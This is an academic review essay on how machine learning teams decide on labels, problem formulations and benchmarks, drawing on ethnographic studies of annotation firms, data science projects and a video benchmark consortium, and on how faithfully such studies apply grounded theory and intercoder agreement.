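Commercial annotators are in a weaker position than doctors who label images, because a team that needs doctors has to listen to their complaints about the task. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied two companies that label images for paying clients. The office in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mostly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The office in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the image.

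The researchers did their fieldwork in June and July 2019. In Sofia, they realised they didn't understand how a client's wishes became instructions, so they also interviewed managers at larger annotation companies and staff at a Berlin firm that buys labelled images. This is an example of theoretical sampling. They conducted 24 interviews in all.

They used constructivist grounded theory and describe their analysis more openly than either of the medical studies that used maps. A table lists their 28 open codes, such as "briefing", "struggle over meaning" and "team agreement", with a short memo on each. They grouped the codes into seven axial categories, including "classification as power exercise", and built the analysis around one core category, "imposition of meaning". A diagram connects the categories as conditions, strategies and consequences.

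In one project, annotators in Sofia labelled faces in private-looking photographs for a facial recognition model. The client emailed instructions that offered two sexes, four age bands and seven ethnic groups, including "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". The list had no entry for "cannot tell", and the age bands overlapped, so a 16-year-old could be labelled either a boy or a man. Ali, who managed the project, was surprised that the researchers found this difficult. "Everything is clear!" he said, zooming in on the skin around someone's eyes. He couldn't recall any annotator asking a question. The company's founder said that annotators who were unsure asked the client and usually followed its answer.

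The project in Buenos Aires is better evidence for imposition because it shows that a client can influence a schema without writing any of it. A large local corporation wanted vehicles at a petrol station counted and sorted, and left the categories to the annotators. The team agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they watched the video. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. The quality analyst said that they tried to guess what the client would value most. The job was a test for a bigger contract, so the team had an obvious reason to consider the client's wishes. To save time, each annotator counted one category, which left nobody to check the counts, and the analyst said the client would not pay for checking.

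Miceli and colleagues interpret all this using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of "symbolic power", the authority to impose meanings that people then take as natural. On this view, the annotators' confidence is part of the problem, since people rarely question a label that seems obvious.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than the evidence for the hierarchy. Most of the annotators in Sofia spoke limited English, the language of the interviews, and the founder had proposed whom to interview. Ali's "everything is clear" could reflect sincere belief, politeness, a small vocabulary or loyalty to the firm. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because they could lose money otherwise. Such workers would produce the same labels as workers who thought those labels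 were correct. The difference would matter to a client who wanted honest answers. The client could pay annotators to voice disagreement they were hiding, but payment alone won't help if they see nothing to disagree about.

The choice of sites also made the core category more likely to emerge. Miceli and colleagues say they picked companies with clear hierarchies so they could trace decisions to people, and that they expected tensions over power to be more visible among vulnerable workers. They found both hierarchy and power, but a study of a volunteer project might have produced "team agreement", which was already one of their codes, as its core category.

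### Who has the last word?

The studies agree that the most important choices about labels come before the labelling, and that people outside medicine or data science, such as lawyers, customers and budget holders, often limit those choices. The studies differ on who decides within those limits.

| Setting | Who seems to have the last word on a label |
|---|---|
| Trial-matching start-up | Staff who interpret both the patient's history and the trial's criteria |
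| Chest X-ray project | Data scientists, after negotiation with doctors |
| Scandinavian AI company | Developers |
| Medical AI researchers | Doctors and hospitals, though researchers choose which ones to rely on |
| Annotation companies | The paying client |

These answers are compatible because the researchers entered at different stages. Miceli and colleagues met annotators after a client had written the instructions, so the client's decision looked final to the annotators. If they had spent their time with the client, as Zając and colleagues did with the X-ray project, they would probably have found people arguing about what the instructions should say. Miceli and colleagues did visit a Berlin firm, but it was not a customer of the two annotation companies, so they could not follow one label from the meeting where it was created to the worker who applied it. None of the other researchers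 did so either. In the invented hospital, an ethnographer could do it by staying from Tuesday's meeting until the third radiologist had judged the last unclear image.

Avlona and Shklovski's account is harder to reconcile with Miceli and colleagues'. In both, workers with little control over the categories make people fit them, but Avlona and Shklovski describe this as care and Miceli and colleagues as imposition. The patients wanted something from the system and had an expert on the phone to help them get it. The people in the photographs had no such aim or help, and the founder in Sofia didn't know whether they knew that anyone was using their pictures. The contrast could come from these different situations or from the different theories the researchers brought. To find out which, a researcher could look at what happens when someone refuses a category. A navigator who finds the patient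 another trial is giving care in Tronto's sense, while one who persuades the patient to describe the illness differently to make a sale is closer to imposition in Bourdieu's sense.

Four of the five studies concern medicine in northern or western Europe, where labellers are often well-paid doctors and the law protects the data. Teams that label hate speech or holiday photographs have cheaper annotators, fewer rules and no profession whose members can tell them that their categories are wrong. Munir and colleagues cover more of this non-medical work. They cite research in which annotators were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, which means that a team's choice of annotators partly determines its labels. But they drew more than half of their 346 papers from two conferences on human-computer interaction and collaborative work, and only 18 from NeurIPS, a leading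 machine learning conference, where they applied a stricter filter. Their sample therefore probably overrepresents researchers who already doubt that there is one right answer.

### When a model suggests the label

The fieldwork at the annotation companies and the three health-technology organisations ran from 2019 to early 2023. Since then, many teams have switched from asking people to produce labels to asking them to check labels proposed by a model. Munir and colleagues regard this as a basic change in the annotator's job. People tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more work. When a model generates millions of examples, staff can only check samples.

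None of the five field studies shows how a team decides to work this way, but their results suggest where to look. The doctors in the X-ray trial reported too many findings because they expected to find something. If a model had marked the images first, they might well have expected whatever it had marked. In the invented hospital, Lena might help the busy third radiologist by showing a model's guess beside each of the roughly 520 unclear images. This would look like a small software change, but it could alter more labels than the decision to drop "cannot tell".

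In *Position*, a recent paper, Högberg and two co-authors recommend that teams test how much such choices matter by constructing several ground truths for the same task and comparing the resulting models. They describe a team that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The team then merged the types into five, and a new model reached 92%. The five-type model isn't necessarily better, because people choosing a landing site for a rover may need a distinction that the team removed.

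They also give a real example of a lost "cannot tell" label. A mushroom dataset that many machine learning researchers use has two classes, edible and poisonous. It is based on a field guide that listed some mushrooms as of unknown edibility, and the dataset's creator put these with the poisonous ones. That is a safe choice for people picking mushrooms to eat, but the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms were unknown, so nobody can now work out how many published results depend on it. In the invented hospital, Lena could still find out if she kept a copy of the old labels. She could train one model with "cannot tell" and one without it, then count the patients whom the two models label differently. An ethnographer could then say whether Tuesday's argument was about something that mattered to patients.

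For the models behind chatbots and image generators, the decisions are more scattered. Developers do much of the training on data without labels. *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (2024), an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that they use human-made answers at this stage only to evaluate the result. They use labels again when they adjust a model to people's preferences. The researchers who did this for a version of GPT-3 hired 40 contractors to supply the judgements, and warned that the group was "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect.

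## How do teams choose the problem and the benchmark?

Before a team can write a list of labels, someone has to decide what the model is for. The labels then affect how the team judges the model, because teams usually test on examples kept out of training but labelled in the same way. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that if the training and test labels share a mistake, the score can't reveal it. The invented hospital team could easily have this problem if a third radiologist also settled the unclear images in its test set. The model could then do well without anyone learning how it handles the patients Holt was worried about.

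### From a good lead to a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas studied a large American e-commerce and media company that they call DataVector. One of the two worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, in a team of eight to eleven people, and led two projects that the paper leaves out. They coded more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes in two rounds on grounded theory principles, looking for categories, themes and the relations between them. The paper follows a single project, which they picked because the work of defining the problem was especially visible in it. They saw similar dynamics in other projects but don't describe them, so readers can't check how typical this one was.

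The project belonged to CarCorp, a subsidiary that collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells those details to dealers as "leads". Brian, a project manager, wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying. Some of the business staff judged a lead by the person's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, which soon came to mean that the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers have different approval processes, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan.

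| Option | Why the team dropped or changed it |
|---|---|
| Match each person to the dealer most likely to lend | Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved |
| Look up exact credit scores | US law requires the person's consent, and people had no reason to give it to a company that doesn't lend |
| Predict the range in which a person's score falls | The companies that supplied the ranges divided them up differently, so they overlapped |
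| Predict whether the score is above 500 | Many records fell in a range that straddled 500, and there the models barely beat a coin flip |
| Add free public data, such as tax statistics by postal area | The models did not improve |
| Buy data from Experian, a credit bureau | The team couldn't test the data before paying, and the online description was unconvincing |

The problem changed most when the team moved from dealers' decisions to credit scores. CarCorp had approximate scores for about 100,000 people, roughly a tenth of its leads, and these had already improved its predictions of who could get finance. The business team hoped that machine learning could estimate scores for everyone else. Market research and word of mouth suggested that approval became much more likely above 500, so a good lead became someone who scored more than 500. This simplified the work of Alex, the data scientist,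 who could now put ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450 into a single "below 500" group. But half the scores in the range 476–525 are above 500 and half are not, so a record marked with that range did not show which group the person belonged in.

The team couldn't use matching at the first step because it lacked the data. At the last step, the Experian data was too expensive, and the project stopped two months later. Cost was arguably a factor in the first step too, since CarCorp hadn't found a way to make reporting decisions worthwhile for the dealers. A team today could have AI agents try dozens of formulations in an afternoon, but it would still need the dealers to share their records.

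The change could have mattered a lot to borrowers. If one local dealer would have financed someone with a score of 480, CarCorp would send that person's details to the dealer under matching, but might send them to nobody under the 500 rule. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, because a model trained on dealers' past decisions would also learn their prejudices, while the 500 rule might lead dealers to consider people they would otherwise have overlooked. The people on the project did not explicitly debate any of this.

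The evidence is weaker for the early steps than for the later ones. The paper's quoted field notes are from June 2017, when Alex was already struggling with the ranges. Its quotations about how "quality" came to mean "financeable" are from November interviews with Brian and Ron, a business analyst, after the project had ended. Ron blamed the failure on the many different reasons people have bad credit. That might explain why the models couldn't learn the 500 rule, but not why CarCorp couldn't improve its leads, which was Brian's aim.

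*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a study of a public-sector machine learning project, limits this problem in a sensible way. The researchers first reconstructed 17 episodes from the project's records, then showed three to five of them to each of six interviewees, who could confirm, complete or correct them.

CarCorp wanted to keep its dealers, and it presumably knew which dealers had renewed and which leads it had sent them. It could have tried to predict renewals from these records, without any data on loan decisions, but Passi and Barocas's account doesn't mention this option. There may have been good reasons not to try it, such as too few dealers to learn from. But a team that replaces each failed option with the nearest workable one can easily lose sight of the original problem. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026) recommends that teams set out several formulations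 of the same business problem at the beginning, and return to them if there is too little data.

Other data scientists seem to work much as Alex did. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 of them in education and health care about how they had chosen what to predict. The paper identifies five strategies for making do with the data at hand, one of which, "swapping", is what CarCorp did. One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but found it hard to predict and swapped to kidney function. The model's inputs were so closely related to the kidney measure that it was unclear whether its predictions revealed anything new.

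Interviewees often accepted a target that didn't quite measure what they cared about, but several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because performance comes as a single number, whereas judging whether a target measures the right thing takes several kinds of evidence. The one clear exception was a team working on coeliac disease. They could predict test results with good accuracy, but the accuracy figure didn't show that the patients with test results had already looked ill to their doctors. The team realised this only after asking how those patients had come to be tested. Because the model was meant for everyone at the clinic, they gave up the project.

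### When a partner arrives with data

CarCorp began with an aim and then looked for data, but a Silicon Valley start-up sometimes looked for large datasets first and let the problem emerge from them, according to Sappington and Serksnyte (2018). Their study, *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, appeared in the proceedings of EPIC, a conference for ethnographers in industry. It describes the company in 2014 and 2015, when Sappington worked there as a senior data scientist. The company was building models to detect disease early, starting with lung nodules on chest X-rays and CT scans.

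Their main example is a meeting with a health insurer after months of negotiating a partnership. The insurer offered investment, records of billions of transactions, and a ready-made problem. It wanted a model that would rank medical practices by how likely they were to commit fraud, so that it could avoid auditing innocent ones. The problem was unrelated to lungs, but the start-up needed data and the deal promised revenue soon.

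Sappington asked whether the insurer could use the same ranking to do more audits. The insurer's representative said that this would be bad for business, though he said future uses were hard to determine. He added that the insurer never audited a practice twice in one year. Sappington had come from a surgical practice that the insurer had audited twice the year before without finding any wrongdoing.

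Sappington and Serksnyte write that this experience was central to the company's decision, but they don't state what the decision was. So the meeting is good evidence that a partner with data can raise a problem nobody inside the company had thought of, but weaker evidence that the data then determined the decision. It also shows how much can depend on who attends. With a different data scientist at the meeting, the company might have heard only about sparing doctors unnecessary paperwork.

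The company called this kind of experience "domain knowledge" and preferred to buy it in. A team member asked a radiologist how he recognised a nodule with spiky edges, which can be a sign of cancer. The radiologist said he compared it with others he had seen over years of experience. The team member told colleagues that radiologists "have diagnostics in their head" and that the company could get the same from the images. The chief executive took this to mean that radiologists would annotate and the company would build. They discussed hiring radiologists full time, but the team member doubted the company would know what to do with them.

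The plan made some sense, because a network that learns from thousands of labelled nodules also, in a sense, compares new ones with old ones. But annotation uses only part of what a radiologist knows. The company was still a long way from a product and couldn't decide which patients it was for: young or old, smokers or non-smokers, Americans who could afford the latest scans or people in poorer countries. A radiologist on the staff might have helped with that question, which the company could not answer by collecting more annotated nodules. In the chest X-ray project that Zając and colleagues followed, doctors at least helped to revise the list of findings.

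Two scenes suggest that the problem went beyond radiology. At a company retreat, with 20 minutes left on the last day, a colleague pointed out that the discussion had drawn on only about half the people present, mainly the engineers. The chief executive denied that anyone had been left out. Another time, the team's only practising doctor read out a letter from a former patient, who thanked him for finding a tumour that others had missed. Colleagues asked a few questions, then moved straight on to an investor meeting. Afterwards, some suggested a committee of former lung cancer patients. They never formed one, partly because everyone had a different patient in mind.

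Sappington trained as both an anthropologist and a data scientist, and when the paper came out both authors worked at Acesio, which Sappington had founded. This background gave the study access that an outsider would be unlikely to get. An ethnographer could have recorded the insurer's claim about audits but wouldn't have known it was false. Sappington also thinks an occasional visitor might have missed moments such as the reading of the letter and left with a completely different picture of the team.

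The drawback is that Sappington was a party to the disputes. Sappington and Serksnyte complain that engineers dismissed other kinds of knowledge, including social science, and Sappington was one of the people whose knowledge the engineers dismissed. The paper does not include the chief executive's side, report any coding procedure or explain how the scenes were chosen, and the letter is a paraphrase. Sappington and Serksnyte disclose all this fairly openly, and the dialogue is believable. Still, the study is more useful as testimony from a well-placed witness than as an analysis that someone else could check.

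Regulators can also steer a start-up towards or away from a problem. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American AI companies. One company had wanted to build a model that could declare a medical test normal. To win Food and Drug Administration approval, it would have had to show that the model could rule out every possible disease, which the entrepreneur thought would mean doing "better than humanly possible". The difficulty and cost of approval contributed to the company's decision to switch to a product she considered more profitable but less useful to society.

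### Choosing how to keep score

Drawing on earlier work, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) distinguishes evaluations by their purpose: engineers use them to find errors, buyers to choose a model, operators and regulators to judge whether a system is ready, and researchers to learn what a model can do. Winecoff and Watkins found that investors and clients often wanted something simpler, a figure above 90%. If a model fell short on "top 3 accuracy", which counts an answer as correct when it is among the model's three best guesses, one company would report top 5 accuracy instead. Another entrepreneur had trained and tested a model on deliberately varied data so that it would work in more places, but it then looked worse than competitors' models, whose makers had used more uniform data.

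The start-up's figure was misleading because the company picked the measure after seeing the result. A shared benchmark should prevent this, since everyone reports the same measure on the same data. Counting the top five guesses is acceptable if everyone does it, and it is one of the two usual measures in action recognition, the task of naming what someone in a video is doing.

Engdahl followed a consortium that was building a shared benchmark from first-person video. Its promotional material illustrates the intended use with someone cooking in smart glasses while an on-screen assistant suggests adding habanero pepper. Almost a thousand people in several countries wore cameras for the project, and about half of the footage shows crafts, cooking, carpentry or housework. *Agreements ‘in the wild’* (2024) describes four standards that the group set and the "alignment work" that each one needed,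 meaning the informal and often invisible effort of getting people to keep to a standard. Engdahl takes the term from research on knowledge infrastructures that builds on Strauss's work.

The group took its definition of everyday life from an annual survey by an American government agency. The survey's categories were convenient, but some were odd (making breakfast counts as a household activity, never as childcare), and they fitted poorly with lives in other countries. Jane, a senior member of the group, therefore asked volunteers about their routines and hobbies and suggested that they film the things they already did that were on the list. When someone mentioned rock climbing, which wasn't on it, she asked them to film that too. Other members set time limits because hours of cycling footage would have added little that a computer could use.

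Engdahl calls turning the activities into data **datafication**. The group chose head-mounted cameras and used several models so that computers wouldn't learn the quirks of one lens. Getting people to film themselves properly was harder. Tom, who ran the recording in one place, held online meetings to show volunteers how to keep their hands in view and what a good recording looked like. He or a colleague then drove to the volunteer's home, helped set up the camera and waited outside in the car. One volunteer spoke of "performance anxiety", and another found the camera a challenge at first but got used to it.

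Annotators at two companies in the Global South wrote about four million sentences describing the footage, which the group estimated at nearly 30 years of work. Seven of these sentences cover six seconds of one scene, in which someone puts down a paint roller, reaches for a cup and so on. To keep the descriptions consistent, the group had two people annotate each five-minute stretch and gave them long guidelines with example sentences. The guidelines told them to imagine describing the video to a colleague who couldn't see it. The annotators recorded what people did with their hands but not why. This style came from the tasks that computer vision researchers already worked on, so the eventual test had influenced the labels well before the group announced any competition.

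The group turned the dataset into a benchmark by defining a set of challenges, such as forecasting what a person will do next, and holding a competition at a conference. The group offered a cash prize to attract entrants, required them to follow common rules, and ran their models on a single platform so that nobody had an advantage in computing power. About a hundred contestants appear on the leaderboards. Outside scientists also reported errors in the data, which the creators corrected.

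Engdahl concludes that the footage isn't really "unscripted" or captured "in the wild", as its creators claim, because people filmed agreed activities in an agreed way and left out things such as visible tattoos. He is right if the phrase means that nobody intervened. But his interviews also suggest a more modest meaning, which he doesn't quite refute. Nobody told the volunteers how to chop an onion, Jane tried to stop them from filming things they never did, and a thousand people's homes are less controlled than a studio. The benchmark can't show whether a model that does well on this footage would also cope with people who never had Tom's lesson in keeping their hands in view, because all of its test footage came from the same project. In a short summary of the study, Engdahl (2024) argues more generally that a benchmark reinforces the limits of its data by making them the standard for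 new models.

Engdahl says much less about how the group chose the challenges, although that choice affects what counts as success more than the choice of camera does. The list of challenges was probably settled before he arrived.

The competition gave the creators evidence that people were using their benchmark, which builders of other benchmarks may lack. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed benchmarks for AI safety, such as tests for bias or for harmful answers about mental health. The developers often didn't know whether anyone was using their work, and only one of them updated a benchmark regularly. Another had planned to maintain his but lost the incentive when he heard nothing back. Those in industry judged their own companies' systems by other means, including deliberate attacks, user logs and user feedback. Five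 people, mostly from the researchers' own network, are too few to show how common this is, but their accounts are a reason not to assume that a published benchmark affects decisions inside a company.

### Who could say no?

Nobody in these three cases simply chose the problem or the test. It is easier to see who could rule out an option. At CarCorp, the business staff stated the aim and supplied the threshold of 500. The data scientists could end a line of work by declaring that there was too little data or that a model had failed, and Passi and Barocas don't report anyone challenging those judgements. The dealers attended no meetings, but they blocked the matching version by not disclosing their decisions.

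In the Silicon Valley start-up, the chief executive and the engineers decided what counted as useful knowledge, under close supervision from investors. The insurer could propose a problem because it had the data. Sappington could object to it as a member of staff, but a consultant with the same audit experience would probably not have been included in the discussion. Radiologists could influence individual labels but apparently not the choice of what to build.

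Power was more spread out in the video consortium. The corporate team had assembled the group and controlled the annotation, while the universities recruited the volunteers and negotiated with them. Volunteers could add an activity or refuse to film one, and outside scientists could get errors corrected. The annotators had much less say, since the guidelines specified what to describe and even how to phrase it.

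Some of these differences come from how the researchers gathered their evidence. Two of the studies had an author who worked as a data scientist and was well placed to see what data scientists ruled out. Engdahl relied mostly on records and interviews, which preserve less of past arguments.

Resource dependency theory, which Winecoff and Watkins use, fits all three cases fairly well. It holds that organisations adapt to whoever controls the things they need to survive. The dealers and the insurer had data that the companies couldn't easily get elsewhere, and the consortium could get no footage without volunteers. The start-up needed radiologists too, but it could use public datasets that were already annotated and pay consultants for more annotations. CarCorp also needed borrowers' details, but it processed nearly two million leads in 2017, so no single borrower had any bargaining power.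 If the project had gone ahead, someone with a score of 480 would have had no way to object to the threshold, and probably no way to find out that it existed.

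## How faithfully are the methods applied, and can AI do the coding?

Passi and Barocas coded their interviews and notes using grounded theory principles, and Högberg followed a grounded theory approach. Such descriptions are common in research on AI practitioners, and they can refer to several rounds of interviews that test a developing theory or to little more than a list of codes.

In 2016, Stol and colleagues examined 98 software engineering articles that mentioned grounded theory or claimed to use it. According to *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), only 16 gave a detailed account of what the researchers had done. Many showed "method-slurring", mixing techniques without following any version of the method coherently. *Qualitative software engineering research* (2017), a small review, found that 60% of qualitative studies used grounded theory, but less than a third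 of the papers discussed saturation.

It still seems common for papers not to discuss saturation. *How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study?* (2026) found only four papers in its sample that discussed it explicitly. Two were grounded theory studies, with 42 and 75 interviews. In a security study, the researchers admitted that they hadn't reached saturation and argued that it might not last anyway, because attackers keep changing their behaviour. People who study AI teams could make a similar argument about their field.

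There seems to be no such count for research on AI practitioners. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review, covering 161 studies. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 studies, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks about it. The review counts how researchers collected their data, not how they analysed it, so a reader has to go through a study's methods section to see how much of grounded theory it used.

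### Four studies and a checklist

*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a research plan published before data collection, lists the core features of grounded theory. Five are fairly easy to look for in a paper: theoretical sampling, analysis during data collection, memos, saturation and a resulting theory. The table compares four studies on these five features.

- **Food diary (2023).** Feng, Coppock and McDonald (2023), in *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?*, had 27 user experience (UX) designers and researchers train a small image classifier and plan an app around it.
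- **Marketing tool (2024).** Subramonyam, Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Content-Centric Prototyping of Generative AI Applications*, watched 13 teams, each with a designer, an engineer and a product manager, build a prototype that writes advertising copy.
- **Data team (2025).** This is the study of technical debt by Graetsch and colleagues.
- **Design values (2026).** Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, gave 18 designers 20 minutes to sketch an AI product around one value, such as privacy, and then interviewed them.

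| Feature | Food diary | Marketing tool | Data team | Design values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical sampling | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; a recruitment firm found people by job | No; one team throughout | Not mentioned |
| Analysis during collection | Implied, but not described | The researchers changed the task after five sessions | Partly; field notes led to new questions | No |
| Memos | Yes | Yes, with screenshots | Yes, with published extracts | Not mentioned |
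| Saturation | Claimed, but not explained | Not mentioned | No; the researchers planned six weeks | Not mentioned |
| Resulting theory | Seven themes and a concept | A named way of prototyping | Categories | A framework with three modes |

"Not mentioned" means that a paper's methods section doesn't mention the practice, though the researchers may have used it without reporting it. None of the four papers mentions theoretical sampling.

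The design values study is the most explicit about using grounded theory, but its method looks the least like it. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues began the analysis after they had finished all the interviews. Two of them coded two transcripts, and the first author turned the results into a codebook, a list of codes with definitions. They tried it on two more transcripts and revised it, and then four of them applied the final version to all 18. The codes did come from the data, so this isn't the same as testing a hypothesis. But if the codebook was final, the researchers could not add a code when a designer said something new in any of the other 14 interviews.

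Their finding about efficiency shows what they lost. Most of the designers chose efficiency from a list of ten values, and the researchers suggest that the designers' daily use of AI tools had narrowed their imagination. The task may also explain the choice, since it was to invent something that would help designers at work, and one designer chose efficiency because of tight deadlines at the studio. If the researchers had noticed the pattern after six interviews, they could have looked for designers who avoid generative AI and seen what they chose. Instead, the study only accepted designers who had used such tools.

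Feng and colleagues describe their analysis as open and axial coding. Two of them first marked the parts of the interview transcripts that seemed interesting, and one then coded only those parts, partly with themes from earlier research in mind. This saves time, but passages that seemed dull at first were never coded. They also recruited people "until we reached saturation" but didn't describe what had stopped changing. Of the 27 participants, 25 were in the United States and only seven had designed with AI before, so it is hard to know what a more varied group would have added.

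Subramonyam and colleagues came close to analysing their data as they collected it. In the first five sessions, they gave teams a beauty product as an example and noticed that the teams designed tools for that product alone. They added a clothing brand and more examples, and later teams designed more general tools. The researchers treated the narrow designs as a flaw in the task. A grounded theorist might have treated them as a discovery about how teams fix on the first example they see, and varied the examples to learn when this happens.

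### Does partial use matter?

A researcher who writes "grounded theory" benefits from the reputation of a demanding method. Reviewers and readers may assume that the researcher went back to the field to test the categories, and give the findings more weight than they would give an ordinary set of interviews. The word "saturation" is especially tempting because it makes the number of participants sound like a result, when it may have depended on the budget for paying them.

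A study can still be good without being good grounded theory. The best finding in the food diary study came from comparing what people said with what they made. Participants told Feng and colleagues that the model's accuracy was the most important thing to report to colleagues, but none of their presentations reported it directly. Many used the tool's bar chart, which shows the model's confidence for a single image. The researchers didn't need theoretical sampling to see this problem. They would have lost nothing by calling the work thematic analysis, the usual name for finding patterns in qualitative data without necessarily building a theory.

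Some researchers leave out a step because they think it would do harm. Engdahl decided against line-by-line coding and worked with "chunks rather than bits". He reread his notes and transcripts repeatedly, indexed each interview with five to ten keywords, and compared passages about the same thing, such as one model or the practice of annotation. He wrote memos on half-formed ideas and returned to the material with these ideas, dropping some and developing others. He also asked questions drawn from theory, such as what Strauss would have seen in the notes. This movement back and forth between concepts and data in search of a plausible explanation is called **abductive reasoning**. Engdahl also counts comments from colleagues and peer reviewers as part of the analysis, since he sometimes went back to the data in response.

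There is a good case for reading in large passages with material like the invented labelling meeting, which lost its order of events when the ethnographer cut it into ten codes. But someone reading this way can more easily overlook a sentence that doesn't fit, and outsiders find it harder to trace how a passage led to a concept.

The missing steps matter most when the conclusions depend on them. Readers know that Engdahl did not code line by line and can judge his concepts accordingly. The claim that AI tools narrow designers' imagination is more open to doubt, because it needs the comparison that theoretical sampling would have provided.

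### A version made for software research

Rashina Hoda, a software engineering researcher, developed socio-technical grounded theory for studies in which people and technology are hard to separate. She expects researchers who use it to understand the technology. In the basic stage, they collect, code and compare data and write memos to develop concepts and categories. In the advanced stage, they develop a theory. Hoda explicitly allows researchers to stop after the basic stage.

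*The Role of Empathy in Software Engineering* (2025) moved to the advanced stage only when a theoretical structure was emerging from the basic one. *A Socio-Technical Grounded Theory on the Effect of Cognitive Dysfunctions* (2024), a study of software developers with ADHD and autism, included real theoretical sampling in its advanced stage. It added engineers without either condition in the third round because more interviews of the same kind would not fill the gaps in its theory. *AI Tool Use and Adoption in Software Development by Individuals and Organizations* (2024) reports following the full method, though its advanced stage had only four targeted interviews.

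*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) shows that AI research can also use the full grounded theory method. The researchers recruited, interviewed and coded in repeated rounds until saturation, then linked their categories into a theory of how practitioners work out what an AI agent should do. Afterwards they asked participants whether the theory matched their experience.

Graetsch and colleagues chose a third option, which they call a "limited application". They ran a case study and used socio-technical grounded theory only to analyse the data. Hoda, who created the method, is a co-author, so this is presumably how Hoda thinks a limited application should work. The team observed 78 sessions totalling 49.5 hours and held 15 conversations to clarify their field notes.

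They also published examples of each step. At one planning meeting, a manager pointed out that correcting a spelling would break users' bookmarks, and suggested waiting for a bigger change so that users would be disturbed only once. The first author gave this the open code "Considering the impact of repeated changes on end users". The researchers grouped it with similar codes under the concept "Considering impact of treatment work on end users" ("treatment" means fixing technical debt). They placed that concept in a subcategory on assessing possible fixes, within a category on carrying them out. A reader who thinks the manager was just putting off a boring job can find the step where the researchers interpreted the remark differently.

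The first author's long experience of industry projects helped, since a newcomer might have heard only a remark about spelling. Five team members accepted an offer to discuss the results. They found the categories representative of their work, and two corrected details about the team's systems and vocabulary. Their feedback is useful evidence that the description is accurate, but weaker evidence that technical debt was the best concept to build the analysis around.

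The phrase "limited application" is a sensible solution to the labelling problem if people read it. Someone skimming the abstract will see "grounded theory" and may expect a theory, but the paper offers categories and doesn't claim to have one.

### Should two coders agree?

Many reviewers want to know whether a second person would have assigned the same codes. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that occur by chance. Suppose two researchers separately read 100 passages from the invented hospital's field notes and decide whether each belongs under "taking doubt out of the schema".

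| | Second researcher: yes | Second researcher: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First researcher: yes** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **First researcher: no** | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 passages, or 0.90. But both of them say "no" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they handed out their answers at random. The chance of two random yeses is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the chance of two random noes is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Together that makes an expected agreement of 0.745. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved:

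κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each researcher had said "yes" to half the passages and they had still agreed on 90, the expected agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80. The number of disagreements is the same in both cases, so a low kappa may partly mean that a code is rare.

Grounded theorists often refuse to calculate intercoder reliability. *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026) explains that good theoretical sampling depends on whether the analyst can develop a theory grounded in the data, not on sample size or agreement between coders. Subramonyam and colleagues saw no strong need for a reliability score because they used a grounded theory approach, and Feng and colleagues calculated none because they wanted to discover themes, not reach agreement. *GenAI Is No Silver Bullet for Qualitative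 Research in Software Engineering* (Ernst and Treude, 2026) similarly argues that agreement statistics suit studies in which people apply ready-made labels, but not interpretive work such as grounded theory.

The reasoning is that researchers can learn more from a disagreement than from an agreement score. In the invented example, one researcher might hear Lena's remark that a model can't learn a shrug as a technical fact, while the other hears an excuse for dropping the label. The explanation of the whole meeting may depend on who is right, but kappa would count this as one disagreement out of ten. Graetsch and colleagues handled a similar dispute by talking. Someone thought one category had too much in it, each author gave reasons, and they split the category into fixes and ways of carrying them out.

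This defence is much weaker when a study uses a fixed codebook and reports counts. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues report that 16 of 18 designers struggled to turn their chosen value into concrete ideas, but other coders might have reached a different number. One author coded each transcript, a second reviewed the coding, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. This process catches slips, but the second author had already seen the first author's codes and may have accepted them too readily, as annotators tend to do with a model's suggestions.

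People who study data labelling have the same trouble with their own labels. A team that discusses every passage until it reaches a consensus, and publishes only the consensus, has dropped its "cannot tell" cases much as the invented hospital did. In an interpretive study, publishing a few of the passages that the coders argued about would help more than reporting a kappa. A paper that counts things should probably include both.

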